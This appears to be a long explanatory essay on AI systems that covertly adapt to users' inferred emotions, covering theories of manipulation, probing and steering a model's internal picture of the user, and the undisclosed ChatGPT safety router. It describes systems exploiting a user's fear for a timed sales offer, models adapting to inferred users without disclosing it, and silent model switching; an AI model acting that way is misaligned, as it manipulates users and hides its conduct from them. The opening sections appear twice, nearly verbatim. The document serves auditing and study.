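# Covert adaptation to users' inferred emotions: how to detect it, test it for manipulation and constrain it

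## What emotion-adaptive systems do, and when adapting becomes manipulating

An emotion-adaptive system is a computer system that changes its responses according to the emotional state it infers in the user. Examples include a voice assistant that speaks more slowly to someone who sounds frightened, a toy that reacts to a child's face, and a tutoring program that offers an easier exercise when a pupil's typing suggests frustration. These systems rely on affect inference, which means estimating how a person feels from signals such as typing, voice, words or heart rate. EU law uses a narrower category that covers only inference from biometric data. Adaptation is covert when nobody tells the user about it and the user cannot readily notice it.

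These systems come out of affective computing, a research field usually dated to 1997, when the computer scientist Rosalind Picard published *Affective Computing*. The field has since produced emotion detectors for text and bodily signals, and chatbots for emotional support. *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) uses "emotional AI" for all hardware and software that reads and reacts to feeling.

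Part of Picard's case for affective computing was that emotion plays an important role in reasoning and decision-making. In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina worries that, for the same reason, a system that can read and steer emotion can also steer deliberation.

### One phone call in four steps

An emotion-adaptive system picks up a signal, infers the user's emotional state from it, changes its response and measures the outcome. Suppose a woman rings her bank because £900 she did not send has left her account, and a voice assistant answers.

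The signal is the caller's voice. She talks fast and loudly, at a higher pitch than most callers, and breaks off mid-sentence. The microphone also picks up her accent, her cold and the traffic behind her, and the sound alone doesn't show which features come from her feelings.

The system estimates the user's emotional state from the signal. The estimate may be an explicit label with a probability, such as "fear, 0.7", which the system stores in its user model (its internal representation of who the user is and how she is doing). Or it may exist only as a pattern of numbers inside a neural network, with no label anyone could look up.

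The assistant then slows down, shortens its sentences and gives her one instruction at a time. Other designs might change the wording, offer a refund, bring in a human, or hand the conversation to a different model, as OpenAI does with some emotional messages.

In the last step, after she has hung up, the bank measures an outcome. This might be whether she managed to block the card, how long the call took, what score she gave it, whether she bought anything, or whether she is still a customer in six months. She never sees this step, and product descriptions can easily omit it. Developers tune the system on whatever the bank measures, so that choice shapes how the system adapts over time. An assistant tuned on blocked cards and one tuned on insurance sales could sound identical in their first week but later respond to the same caller differently.

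Each step can go wrong separately. A system may read the caller's emotion correctly but respond badly, or misread it and do no harm because slow, clear speech suits almost anyone who is missing £900. An accuracy figure measures only how well the system infers an emotional state from a signal.

### Labels and scales

One of two common ways to record the inferred state is a short list of categories such as fear, anger, sadness and joy, in the tradition of the psychologists Paul Ekman and Robert Plutchik. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures of emotion recognition to these lists. The lists rely on the assumption that people everywhere express emotions in the same way, which psychologists have contested at length. They also lose distinctions, such as the one between frustration and anger, and omit whom or what the emotion is directed at.

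The alternative is to place the person on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (sluggish to activated). If both scales run from −1 to 1, the bank's caller might score −0.7 for valence and 0.8 for arousal, while a customer bored by hold music might score −0.3 and −0.6. The system then doesn't have to label frustration as anger, and it can detect that a caller is calming down before any label would change. But fear and fury get almost the same scores because both are unpleasant and highly activated, though a bank ought to treat a frightened customer and a furious one differently.

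Like emotion categories, the scales don't capture whom or what an emotion is directed at. A caller who is angry at a thief can get the same label and coordinates as one who is angry at the bank for ignoring three earlier warnings. An assistant that soothes both callers helps the first but may be deflecting the second's complaint about the bank.

### Affective dialog, a setting on the market

Google sells emotion-adaptive AI to businesses that build voice agents on its Gemini models. Google Cloud's guide for these businesses, *Gemini Live API overview*, lists a feature called affective dialog, which adapts "response style and tone to match the user's input expression". The feature comes with gemini-3.8-live, which is generally available and which Google recommends for fast voice agents.

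Developers turn on affective dialog by setting `enable_affective_dialog` to true, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*. LiveKit, a partner company, sets it to false by default in its connecting software, according to its *Gemini Live API* documentation. Whether a bank's callers encounter the feature therefore depends on how the bank or its contractor configures it.

Google's instructions for the switch are a sentence and a few lines of code. They include no emotion score for the developer and no notice for the person speaking, though a developer can write a notice. In terms of the four steps, the signal is the caller's audio, the inferred state is not visible, the changed response is style and tone, and the outcome is whatever the deployer decides to measure.

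"Match" could mean that the voice mirrors a frightened caller's emotion or that it calms her, which are nearly opposite behaviours. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, which gives instructions for an earlier generation of models, was more cautious, saying only that the model "attempts to understand and respond" to tone of voice and emotional expression. Google Cloud's current list of uses includes agents that triage everyday banking requests, guides to healthcare facilities and companions for learners, but it cites no evidence that affective dialog improves any of them.

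### The case for adapting

There is a strong argument for a bank assistant that speaks more slowly to a frightened caller, despite the lack of published evidence. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, borrows from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa the view that emotions limit which facts a person takes into account and which options seem available. The caller is so focused on the missing money that she doesn't consider whether she read a passcode to a stranger that morning. She needs to answer that question to stop the next payment. If a slower voice helps her do so, the adaptation has restored some of her judgement.

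Human clerks adapt to people's emotions without asking permission, and a clerk who read the same script at the same pace to panicking and bored people would be bad at the job. Announcing the adaptation as it happens might spoil it, since hearing "I can hear that you are panicking" is not calming. Farina, who is mainly worried about manipulation, grants that in health settings people who cannot control the intensity of an emotion may want a system that nudges them away from it. Bakir and colleagues report that advocates also point to coaching and education.

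Every voice has some tone, so the bank cannot avoid influencing the caller's mood, but this does not settle which tone it should use or for what purpose. The argument that the bank may as well influence the mood well, since it must influence it somehow, also comes up in the debate over nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) answers it with the example of a packed subway car. Passengers will bump into each other whatever they do, but that does not entitle a job applicant to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes.

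So the case depends on whether the caller benefits, and for this call it seems to me common sense that the caller does benefit if the inference is right.

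## What emotion-adaptive systems do, and when adapting becomes manipulating

An emotion-adaptive system is a computer system that changes its responses according to the emotional state it infers in the user. Examples include a voice assistant that speaks more slowly to someone who sounds frightened, a toy that reacts to a child's face, and a tutoring program that offers an easier exercise when a pupil's typing suggests frustration. Affect inference means estimating how a person feels from signals such as typing, voice, words or heart rate. EU law has a narrower category that covers only inference from biometric data. Adaptation is covert when nobody tells the user about it and the user cannot readily notice it.

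These systems come from affective computing, a research field usually dated to 1997, when the computer scientist Rosalind Picard published the book *Affective Computing*. *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) uses "emotional AI" for all hardware and software that reads and reacts to feelings, whether through text, voice, cameras or body sensors.

One of Picard's arguments for the field was that emotion plays an important part in reasoning and decision-making. In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina starts from the same premise and worries that a system that can read and steer people's emotions can also steer their deliberation.

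### One phone call in four steps

An emotion-adaptive system works in four steps: it detects a signal, infers the user's emotional state, changes its response and measures the outcome. Suppose a woman rings her bank about a £900 payment from her account that she did not make, and a voice assistant answers.

The system infers the user's emotions from her voice. She talks fast and loudly, at a high pitch, and breaks off in the middle of sentences. The microphone also picks up her accent, her cold and the traffic behind her, which the system has to separate from the signs of emotion.

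The system estimates the user's emotional state from the signal. It may record the estimate in its user model (its internal record of who the user is and what state she is in) as an explicit label with a probability, such as "fear, 0.7". Or the estimate may exist only as a pattern of numbers inside a neural network, with no label anyone could look up.

The assistant then slows down, shortens its sentences and gives her one instruction at a time. Other systems might change the wording, offer a refund, bring in a human, or hand the conversation to a different model, as OpenAI has done with some emotional messages.

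In the last step, after she has hung up, the bank measures an outcome, such as whether she managed to block the card, how long the call took, whether she bought anything, or whether she is still a customer six months later. She never sees this step, and product descriptions can easily omit it. But if developers tune the system on that measure, it shapes how the system comes to adapt. An assistant tuned on blocked cards and one tuned on insurance sales could sound identical in their first week and differ later.

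The steps can fail separately. A system may read the caller correctly and respond badly, or misread her and still do no harm, because slow, clear speech suits almost anyone who is missing £900. An accuracy figure measures only how well the system infers the caller's state from the signal.

### Labels and scales

Designers have two common ways to represent the inferred state. One is a short list of categories such as fear, anger, sadness and joy, following the psychologists Paul Ekman and Robert Plutchik. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures of emotion recognition to these lists. The lists rest on the assumption that people everywhere express emotions alike, which psychologists have contested. They also group distinct emotions together, for example by counting frustration as anger, and leave out the target of the emotion, such as whom or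 what a person is angry at.

The alternative is to place the person on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from sluggish to activated. On scales from −1 to 1, the bank's caller might sit at −0.7 for valence and 0.8 for arousal, while a bored customer on hold might sit at −0.3 and −0.6. The system doesn't have to label frustration as anger, and it can register that a caller is calming down before any label would change. The drawback is that fear and fury get almost the same scores, because both are unpleasant and highly activated, though a bank ought to treat a frightened customer and a furious one differently.

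Like the categories, the scales don't show who or what an emotion is directed at. A caller angry at the thief and one angry at the bank for ignoring three earlier warnings can produce the same label and the same coordinates. An assistant that soothes both helps the first but may be dismissing the second caller's complaint.

### Affective dialog, a setting on the market

Google offers this kind of adaptation to companies that build voice agents on its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* lists a feature called affective dialog, which adapts "response style and tone to match the user's input expression". The feature comes with gemini-3.8-live, a generally available model that Google recommends for fast voice agents.

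Developers turn on affective dialog by setting `enable_affective_dialog` to true, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*. LiveKit, a partner company, leaves it off by default in its connecting software, according to its *Gemini Live API* documentation. Whether a bank's callers encounter the feature can therefore depend on a line of code written by the bank or its contractor.

Google's instructions for the switch are a few lines long. They don't mention an emotion score for the developer to read or a notice for the person speaking, though a developer can write such a notice. In terms of the four steps, the signal is the caller's audio, the inferred state is not visible, the changed response is style and tone, and the outcome is whatever the deployer decides to measure.

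"Match" could mean that the voice mirrors a frightened caller or that it steadies her, which are nearly opposite behaviours. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, which covered an earlier generation of models, was more guarded and said that the model "attempts to understand and respond" to tone of voice and emotional expression. The current overview suggests using the Live API for agents that triage everyday banking requests, among other things, but cites no evidence that affective dialog helps callers.

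### The case for adapting

There is still a strong argument for a bank assistant that slows down, based on how fear affects attention. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, borrows from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa the view that emotions set patterns of salience, limiting which facts a person takes into account and which options seem live. The caller is so focused on the missing money that she doesn't consider whether she read a passcode to a stranger that morning, which she needs to work out to stop the next payment. If a slower voice helps her do that, the adaptation has restored some of her judgement.

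Human clerks adapt to people's emotions without asking permission, and they would be bad at the job if they read the same script at the same pace to someone panicking and someone bored. Announcing the adaptation as it happens might even stop it from working, since few people calm down when told they sound panicked. Farina, whose main concern is manipulation, grants that people who cannot control the intensity of an emotion may want a system that nudges them away from it.

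It matters which tone the bank picks and what for, even though every voice has some tone and will affect the caller's mood. Another argument for adapting is that, since the bank cannot avoid this effect, it may as well produce it well. The same argument comes up in the debate over nudges, small changes to how a choice appears that steer people without removing options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) replies that passengers on a packed subway car will bump into each other whatever they do, but this does not entitle a job applicant to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes.

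So the case for adapting depends on the benefit to the caller. That benefit is a good reason to speak more slowly, but it doesn't justify everything else a bank could do knowing that she is frightened.

### Harms that need no manipulator

Ifländer and colleagues classify possible harms by what the system does (detect emotion, elicit it, or interact with the user), who bears the harm, and how long the harm takes to appear. A detector that misreads one caller harms one person in one exchange, but if it repeatedly misclassifies one group's speech as angry, the injustice to that group is greater than the sum of the individual errors. A chatbot that always takes the user's side can harm a friend the user is quarrelling with, even if that friend has never used the product.

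Across these cells they find three recurring types of harm. Fairness and bias harms come from systematically misreading particular groups. Relational harms come from attachment to a system that has nothing at stake, and from the loss of patience with people that may follow. In the third type, which they call affective self-alienation, a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect the system's shaping more than her own history. The new responses may feel authentic to her, so asking her about them won't show whether this has happened.

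This can happen without anyone intending it. On their definition, a system is affectively unsafe if it infers, optimises over or influences emotional states and causes harm by doing so in normal use. Their starkest example is a recommender that showed a teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content before the teenager's suicide. The harm came from the accumulation of content, so a test of single outputs would have missed it.

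Manipulation can contribute to several of these harms, and the public also worries about manipulation itself. Bakir and colleagues ran ten focus groups and then surveyed 2,068 UK adults. Large majorities were concerned about manipulation through emotion profiling on social media and in children's toys. Whether a given product deserves that concern depends on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers still dispute.

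### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Persuasion appeals openly to someone's judgement. Coercion leaves only one acceptable option, and the coerced person knows it. A manipulator influences the decision unnoticed, usually by exploiting a cognitive or emotional weakness. The article treats hiddenness as the only necessary condition, though targeting the individual makes the manipulation worse. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, however, includes exploiting vulnerabilities in its definition of online manipulation.

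They test the view on a person who loves martinis and ought not to drink. Some friends tempt her by parading martinis in front of her, but this is not manipulation because she can see what they are doing. Other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing she will see them. On this view, these friends have manipulated her, even though the articles help keep her sober and she agrees that she should not drink.

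Susser and colleagues take their example of emotion-adaptive technology from a leaked Facebook strategy document, which an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. According to the newspaper, Facebook could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and advertisers could target those moments. Facebook denied offering tools to target people by emotional state. Susser and colleagues conclude that the practice, if it happened, was undoubtedly manipulative.

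The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a graphic warning on a cigarette packet must also explain the psychology that makes it work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because smokers already understand roughly who put the picture there and why. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings, smokers would be wrong about this, and the influence would be hidden in the sense that matters.

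Noggle defines manipulation differently, as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. A belief should be true and relevant, a desire should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do, and an emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. In his example, Jill fears losing her job, and she and Jack are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to hold her ground. Even if everything he says is true and Jill sees what he is doing, he is manipulating her, because he is focusing her attention on a fear that is irrelevant to the decision.

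On Noggle's account, whether such influence is manipulative depends on whether it moves a person toward or away from the ideals the influencer holds for them. A therapist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement is doing what Noggle calls non-rational counselling, which can be entirely benign. A sincere bigot who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone either, though Noggle thinks he may be doing something worse. The account is awkward to enforce because one has to know what the influencer believed, which Noggle concedes is very difficult in practice. In recent work he widens it into the Mistake Account, which also covers pressure that gets people to act against their own better judgement.

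Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* describes manipulation as careless influence. In his account, someone acts manipulatively when they want another person to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without regard to whether it reveals to that person any reasons to do so. Klenk mainly argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of his cases, Zaire, a marketing expert, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why they reach her, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

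Klenk also finds it odd that, on the hidden-influence view, an influence stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. Whether she is wronged then depends on how alert she is, and governments could take this as a reason to educate the public and leave firms alone. The objection is serious, but Susser and colleagues have a partial answer. They apply their test to manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, so a practice can still be manipulative even if one user notices it.

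An advantage of Klenk's account for software is that it doesn't require anyone to intend to manipulate. A team meets the definition if it adopts push notifications because they raise engagement, and would have adopted them whether or not they showed users a reason to come back. The disadvantage is that the definition also covers many sales pitches and many things parents say to small children. Klenk accepts this by treating "manipulation" as a neutral word and asking separately whether a given case is wrong. He later renamed the idea the indifference view in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" made readers think of lazy people.

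The accounts disagree most about influence that is kind but covert. Susser and colleagues count the friends with the calorie articles as manipulators, while Noggle counts them as counsellors. For Klenk, it depends on whether they chose the articles because the articles gave her reasons. Noggle and Klenk can call open guilt trips manipulation, but Susser and colleagues do not. They say the target either could not resist, which is coercion, or knowingly gave in to a bad reason.

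### Four working questions

An auditor cannot wait for this to be settled, and does not need to. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that applied work should identify the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. The three accounts together suggest four questions worth asking.

Whether adapting becomes manipulating depends partly on what the system infers. Jack could not have used Jill's fear without knowing about it, and a system that infers a user's moment of weakness lets its deployer use that weakness in the same way. More accurate inference doesn't remove this risk. Farina argues that as systems improve, the problem changes from having too little information about people's emotions to having too much.

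A system that slows its voice in response to a user's inferred emotion leaves the facts and options unchanged. It affects the user's decision more directly when it changes which facts it mentions, which options it shows, or the timing or price of an offer.

Klenk's test for notifications is based on whose goal the change serves. The measured outcome is the best place to look for the answer. A goal that the system serves without the user's knowledge is a hidden incentive. The operator's and user's goals can overlap, and there is nothing sinister about a bank saving money because callers calm down and block their cards.

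One test for manipulation is whether the user would still accept the treatment if told in one plain sentence what the system inferred, what it changed and why. This is different from whether the influence would still work, since advertisements can influence even people who understand how they work. The sentence need not explain the psychology, any more than a cigarette warning does, but it must correct any false assumption the user was relying on.

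### A calmer tone, a timed offer and a referral

Three versions of the bank call show how the questions apply. In the first, the assistant only slows down. In the second, it waits until the caller sounds most frightened, then offers her fraud insurance at £8 a month. In the third, the caller says she cannot go on, and the assistant asks her to hold and transfers her to a crisis line without telling her where the call is going.

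| | Calmer tone | Timed sales offer | Unannounced referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system infer? | Fear | The peak of her fear | Risk of suicide |
| What changes? | Pace and sentence length | The moment of an offer | Who is on the line |
| Whose goal does it serve? | Hers, and the bank's where they agree | The bank's | Hers, as the bank sees it |
| Would it survive disclosure? | Very probably | Probably not | Often, but not always |

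The calmer tone passes fairly easily. She can hear the voice, and most people assume that whoever answers a bank's phone will try to sound calm, so no ordinary assumption is false. On Noggle's account, the tone moves her towards a state in which she can attend to what matters. If the caller is instead the man whose three warnings the bank ignored, his anger is warranted, and an assistant that soothes him until he drops his complaint moves him away from the emotion that fits his situation. The tone may be identical in both calls, so an auditor who listened only to the voice would miss the difference.

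The timed offer counts as manipulation on all three accounts, though it may escape Noggle's definition if the seller sincerely thinks the customer needs the insurance. It is hidden, exploits a weakness, and targets one person's worst moment. It does to her roughly what Jack did to Jill. If the bank chose the moment because frightened people buy, it is careless in Klenk's sense. But the bank might offer insurance to everyone who reports a fraud, which can be tested by making the same report in a steady voice. If the offer comes at the same point, it is triggered by the fraud report rather than by her fear, and the remaining complaint is about pushy selling.

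The referral is the hardest case to classify. Susser and colleagues would probably count it as manipulation if the bank hid the destination to stop her hanging up, though they accept that a good enough reason can justify manipulation. Noggle would call it benign if the bank sincerely meant to bring her closer to what she has reason to want. Under Klenk's definition, it is manipulation if the bank cared about her reasons but not about showing them to her, as parents may do with small children.

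The inference may also be wrong. "I can't go on" might mean that she can't go on holding the phone with a baby in her arms, and a woman who called about a stolen £900 could reasonably complain about being transferred to a crisis counsellor without being told. Disclosure has much less of a downside here than it does for the calmer tone. The assistant can say that it is worried by what she said, offer to connect her to someone who can help, and give her the number in case she hangs up. Some callers will refuse the offer but would have stayed on the line if they had been transferred without being asked. A bank that keeps transferring callers silently should be able to show that this loss is real and large.

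## Finding out whether a product infers emotion and acts on it

The bank examples were based on the assumption that the assistant infers the caller's fear. An auditor of a real product has to establish that it infers emotion, and then that the inference changes its responses. A company may compute an emotion score but use it only in a monthly report, and a voice assistant may sound gentle to everyone without inferring anything.

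The way to detect emotion inference depends on where it happens. A separate classifier may output a score, a speech model may respond directly to tone, or a language model may form an internal representation of the user that nobody designed.

### Where the inference can happen

In some products, a separate classifier turns a message or recording into a score such as "distress, 0.8", and another part of the product acts on it. This arrangement is the easiest to detect because the score has to pass between components. The score usually has a field name in the developer's documentation and appears in server logs. If an outside company supplies the classifier, the recordings go to that company and the contract should mention them. An auditor with access to the code can check which components use the score. She can also change the score without changing the message and see whether the reply changes.

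A speech model can turn audio into audio without outputting an emotion score in between. Google's affective dialog is a setting on such a model, so the configuration file shows whether it is on. An auditor can also trace what data reaches the language model. Some voice products convert speech to text and pass on only the text, so the caller's tone can't affect the reply, though her words can. If the audio reaches the model, the auditor has to test it from outside. She can have an actor record one sentence both calmly and fearfully, play each recording many times, and check whether the replies differ more between the two recordings than between repeats of the same one. Volume or speed alone might cause a difference, so she also needs a loud, fast recording of someone cheerful.

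A user model can form inside a language model because knowing how a writer feels makes the writer's next words easier to predict. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a frustrated customer, who phrases things differently from a satisfied one. A company can therefore truthfully state that its chatbot has no emotion-recognition feature while the chatbot still responds to emotion. Documentation and logs are little help in detecting this. Testers can still compare the chatbot's replies to contrasting prompts, and anyone with access to the numbers inside the model can examine those too. A bank that rents its model over the internet usually has no such access, so the developer would have to examine them or let an auditor do it.

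### Reading and rewriting a model's picture of the user

At each of its layers, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. To build a probe for frustration, a researcher collects conversations with frustrated and neutral users, records the hidden states, and fits the weights so that the sum is higher for the frustrated users. If the probe also works on new conversations, the hidden state contains information that distinguishes the two groups.

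The model may not use that information, however. Steering tests whether it does. The researcher averages the hidden states for frustrated users, subtracts the average for neutral users, and adds the difference to the hidden state while the model answers a neutral message. If the model then answers as it would a frustrated user, the difference affects its behaviour.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, combine reading and steering in one method. By a "belief" they mean the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers when asked a multiple-choice question about its user. The method has four steps:

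1. The researchers show the model a conversation and ask it about the user. One question asks for the user's most likely emotional state, with options such as "irritated", "sad" and "overwhelmed". They vary the wording, rotate the order of the options and average the probabilities.
2. They take the hidden state h at the end of the conversation and compress it into a user vector of 128 numbers, v = Ah, where A is a table of weights.
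3. They put the same question to a second copy of the model that has not seen the conversation, and add the user vector to its hidden state through another table of weights, B. The new hidden state is h′ = h + Bv.
4. They adjust A and B, but not the model itself, until the second copy's answers come as close as possible to the original ones. Their measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

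The second copy never receives the conversation, so anything in its answers that is specific to that conversation has to come through the 128 numbers. Holmov and colleagues trained the tables on about 50,000 conversations, a mix of real chats and prompts written to get around safety rules.

They tested the method on three small open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the compressed user vector has one thirty-second as many numbers as the full hidden state. Probes scored a macro-F1 of 0.67 on the user vector, compared with 0.70 on the full hidden state and 0.32 on random vectors. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common answers equal weight. Here it measures agreement with the model's own answers, so a probe can score well even if the model is wrong about its users.

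In the steering test, the researchers tried to change the model's answer about the user, for example from "male" to "female", across 86 pairs of values with 50 test items each. Writing to the learned user vector flipped 78% of Llama's answers, compared with 21% for ordinary steering on the full hidden state and 13% for a random vector of the same size. The advantage was smaller in the other two models, at 51% against 38% in Qwen3-8B and 44% against 21% in OLMo-3-7B. Editing the vector also changed free text written from the same prompt, including a story's protagonist and a film recommendation.

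These figures are stronger evidence that models infer user attributes in general than that they infer emotion. They pool thirteen attributes, mostly demographics, interaction style, trust in AI and ways of reasoning. Only one describes momentary emotion, with the values neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited. In Llama, the group of eight attributes that includes emotion had an average flip rate of 83%, but that average is weak evidence about emotion alone. The conversations also had limited emotional variety, at least by OLMo's labels, which were "neutral" for 82% of them.

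Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. In several model families, they traced the inference of emotions from text to specific regions of the model. They then altered the model's internal representation of appraisals, a person's evaluations of a situation, which give rise to emotions according to one psychological theory. The model's output changed in the direction the theory predicts.

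### Showing users the picture

The same techniques could let users see what a chatbot infers about them. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues designed a dashboard to make conversational AI more transparent and controllable, using probes and steering for attributes such as demographics. Holmov and colleagues build on this work. A version for emotions might show "frustrated" beside the chat and let the user change it to "neutral".

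The case for such a dashboard is that models seldom disclose this information. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhong and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce, which found that frontier models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is, but that their outputs rarely mention it. That study concerns identity, so it does not show how often models adapt to a user's mood without disclosing it.

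A dashboard would show the probe's mistakes, and its controls might change more than the user intends. When Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute in Llama, an average of 37% of the answers about the other attributes changed too. A user who corrected "angry" to "calm" could unknowingly alter the model's estimate of her education or income. A dashboard that only displays the estimate avoids these unintended changes but gives her less control.

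### What happens inside Claude when a user is sad

The most detailed study of emotion inside a deployed model is by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. To get an "emotion vector" for each emotion, they averaged the hidden states over its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

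They then tried messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog had died that morning, and the "sad" and "loving" vectors were both active just before Claude's reply began. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages in this test, including one about a break-in and one about a job interview. The researchers take this as a sign of a general tendency towards empathetic replies.

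This result leaves open whether the vector represents the user's sadness or the tone of the coming reply. To distinguish the two, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which they should differ, such as one from a user who had just lost a job after fifteen years and one from a user who called the last answer useless. They measured the vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The two sets of measurements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11, and the "loving" vector rose between the two points in every case. Measurements at the opening marker predicted the emotional content of the reply better than those at the end of the user's message, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59.

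Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely separates the user's emotion from the assistant's, but it has no vector reserved for the user. Researchers varied both parties' emotions in written dialogues and found one set of vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. The two sets point in nearly unrelated directions. Replacing the user and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same pattern. An auditor who wants to read the user's emotion therefore needs the current-speaker vectors on the user's text and the other-speaker vectors on the assistant's text.

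The researchers also did not find a signal that stays on for as long as a user is sad. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. Claude can still draw on earlier text that shows the user is sad, even if the "sad" vector's activation drops while it explains how to donate a dog bed.

Sofroniew and colleagues also showed that the vectors affect what the model does. Adding the "hostile" vector while Claude processed descriptions of activities made it less likely to choose those activities, and adding the "blissful" vector made it more likely to choose them. The experiment tested the assistant's preferences, not how much a user's sadness changes the advice she gets. The researchers also stress that none of their results imply that the model feels anything.

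### How ChatGPT users found the safety router

ChatGPT is a public example of a product that changes its response after inferring distress. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. A component called a router would choose the model in real time, regardless of which one the user had picked.

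OpenAI made the change to protect users. In its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to prompt into breaking them. The company was also facing US lawsuits over the suicide of a teenager whom ChatGPT had allegedly helped write a suicide note, according to heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*.

Users noticed the router in late September. Some looked at the technical data that ChatGPT sends to the browser with each reply and found the name of a model they had not chosen, gpt-5-chat-safety. A pseudonymous user collected 48 exchanges and published them in Lex (2025), *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. One field in the data showed that an automatic switcher was on, and another gave the name of the model that had replied.

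Lex also compared two requests to condense an earlier reply. The plain request went to the ordinary model, while the one that began "That's amazing, Nexus" (Lex's name for the chatbot's persona) went to the safety model. From examples like this, Lex concluded that any emotional or personal message triggers the switch.

The logs are good evidence that the router handled some messages that showed no distress. They don't support Lex's broader conclusion, because the second request added both praise and a persona's name, and either could have triggered the switch. Sending each alone would have separated their effects. Each version would also need repeating, and 48 exchanges from one person's account cannot show how the router handles other users' messages.

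Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on 28 September in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). He said OpenAI was testing a system that may switch models when conversations touch on "sensitive and emotional topics", a wider category than acute distress. Each switch was temporary and applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Turley added that OpenAI wanted to learn from real use before a wider release, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*.

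This did not satisfy many paying subscribers. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that they could not turn the routing off, and quoted one who called the model menu "UI theater". The Decoder reported that users got no notification of a switch. Switches sometimes left traces, though. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user described replies labelled "GPT-5 used" while the menu still showed the older GPT-4o.

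On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to recognise distress better, and began sending these conversations there instead when the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it made the change because GPT-5 Instant now handled them as well as the reasoning model did. After the release of GPT-5.2 Instant, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had stopped routing free users' sensitive queries to a reasoning model, partly because the new Instant model handled them better. The dispute over GPT-4o ended in February 2026, when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

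According to the October notes, ChatGPT will continue to name the active model when asked. The entries from then until August 2026 list no change to this and no notice that appears at the moment of a switch. Even an unexpected model name doesn't prove that the system classified the user's message as distressed, since ChatGPT also switches some paying users to a smaller model when they reach a usage limit.

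OpenAI has published evidence that its protective changes help. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. When clinicians compared the models' answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That supports sending a person in crisis to a better model, but the comparison did not test whether the switch has to be silent. OpenAI also acknowledges that detecting such rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. A label reading "a different model answered this message" would have little downside, and users flagged by mistake would at least know why the tone had changed.

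In May 2026 OpenAI described a further measure, in which a model writes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or intent to harm others. ChatGPT uses them in later chats when a serious concern arises. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses across conversations rose by 39% in OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may contain errors, but the announcement mentions no way for users to see or correct them. They are the easiest kind of user model for an auditor to inspect because they are written in ordinary language.

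### How an investigation can go wrong

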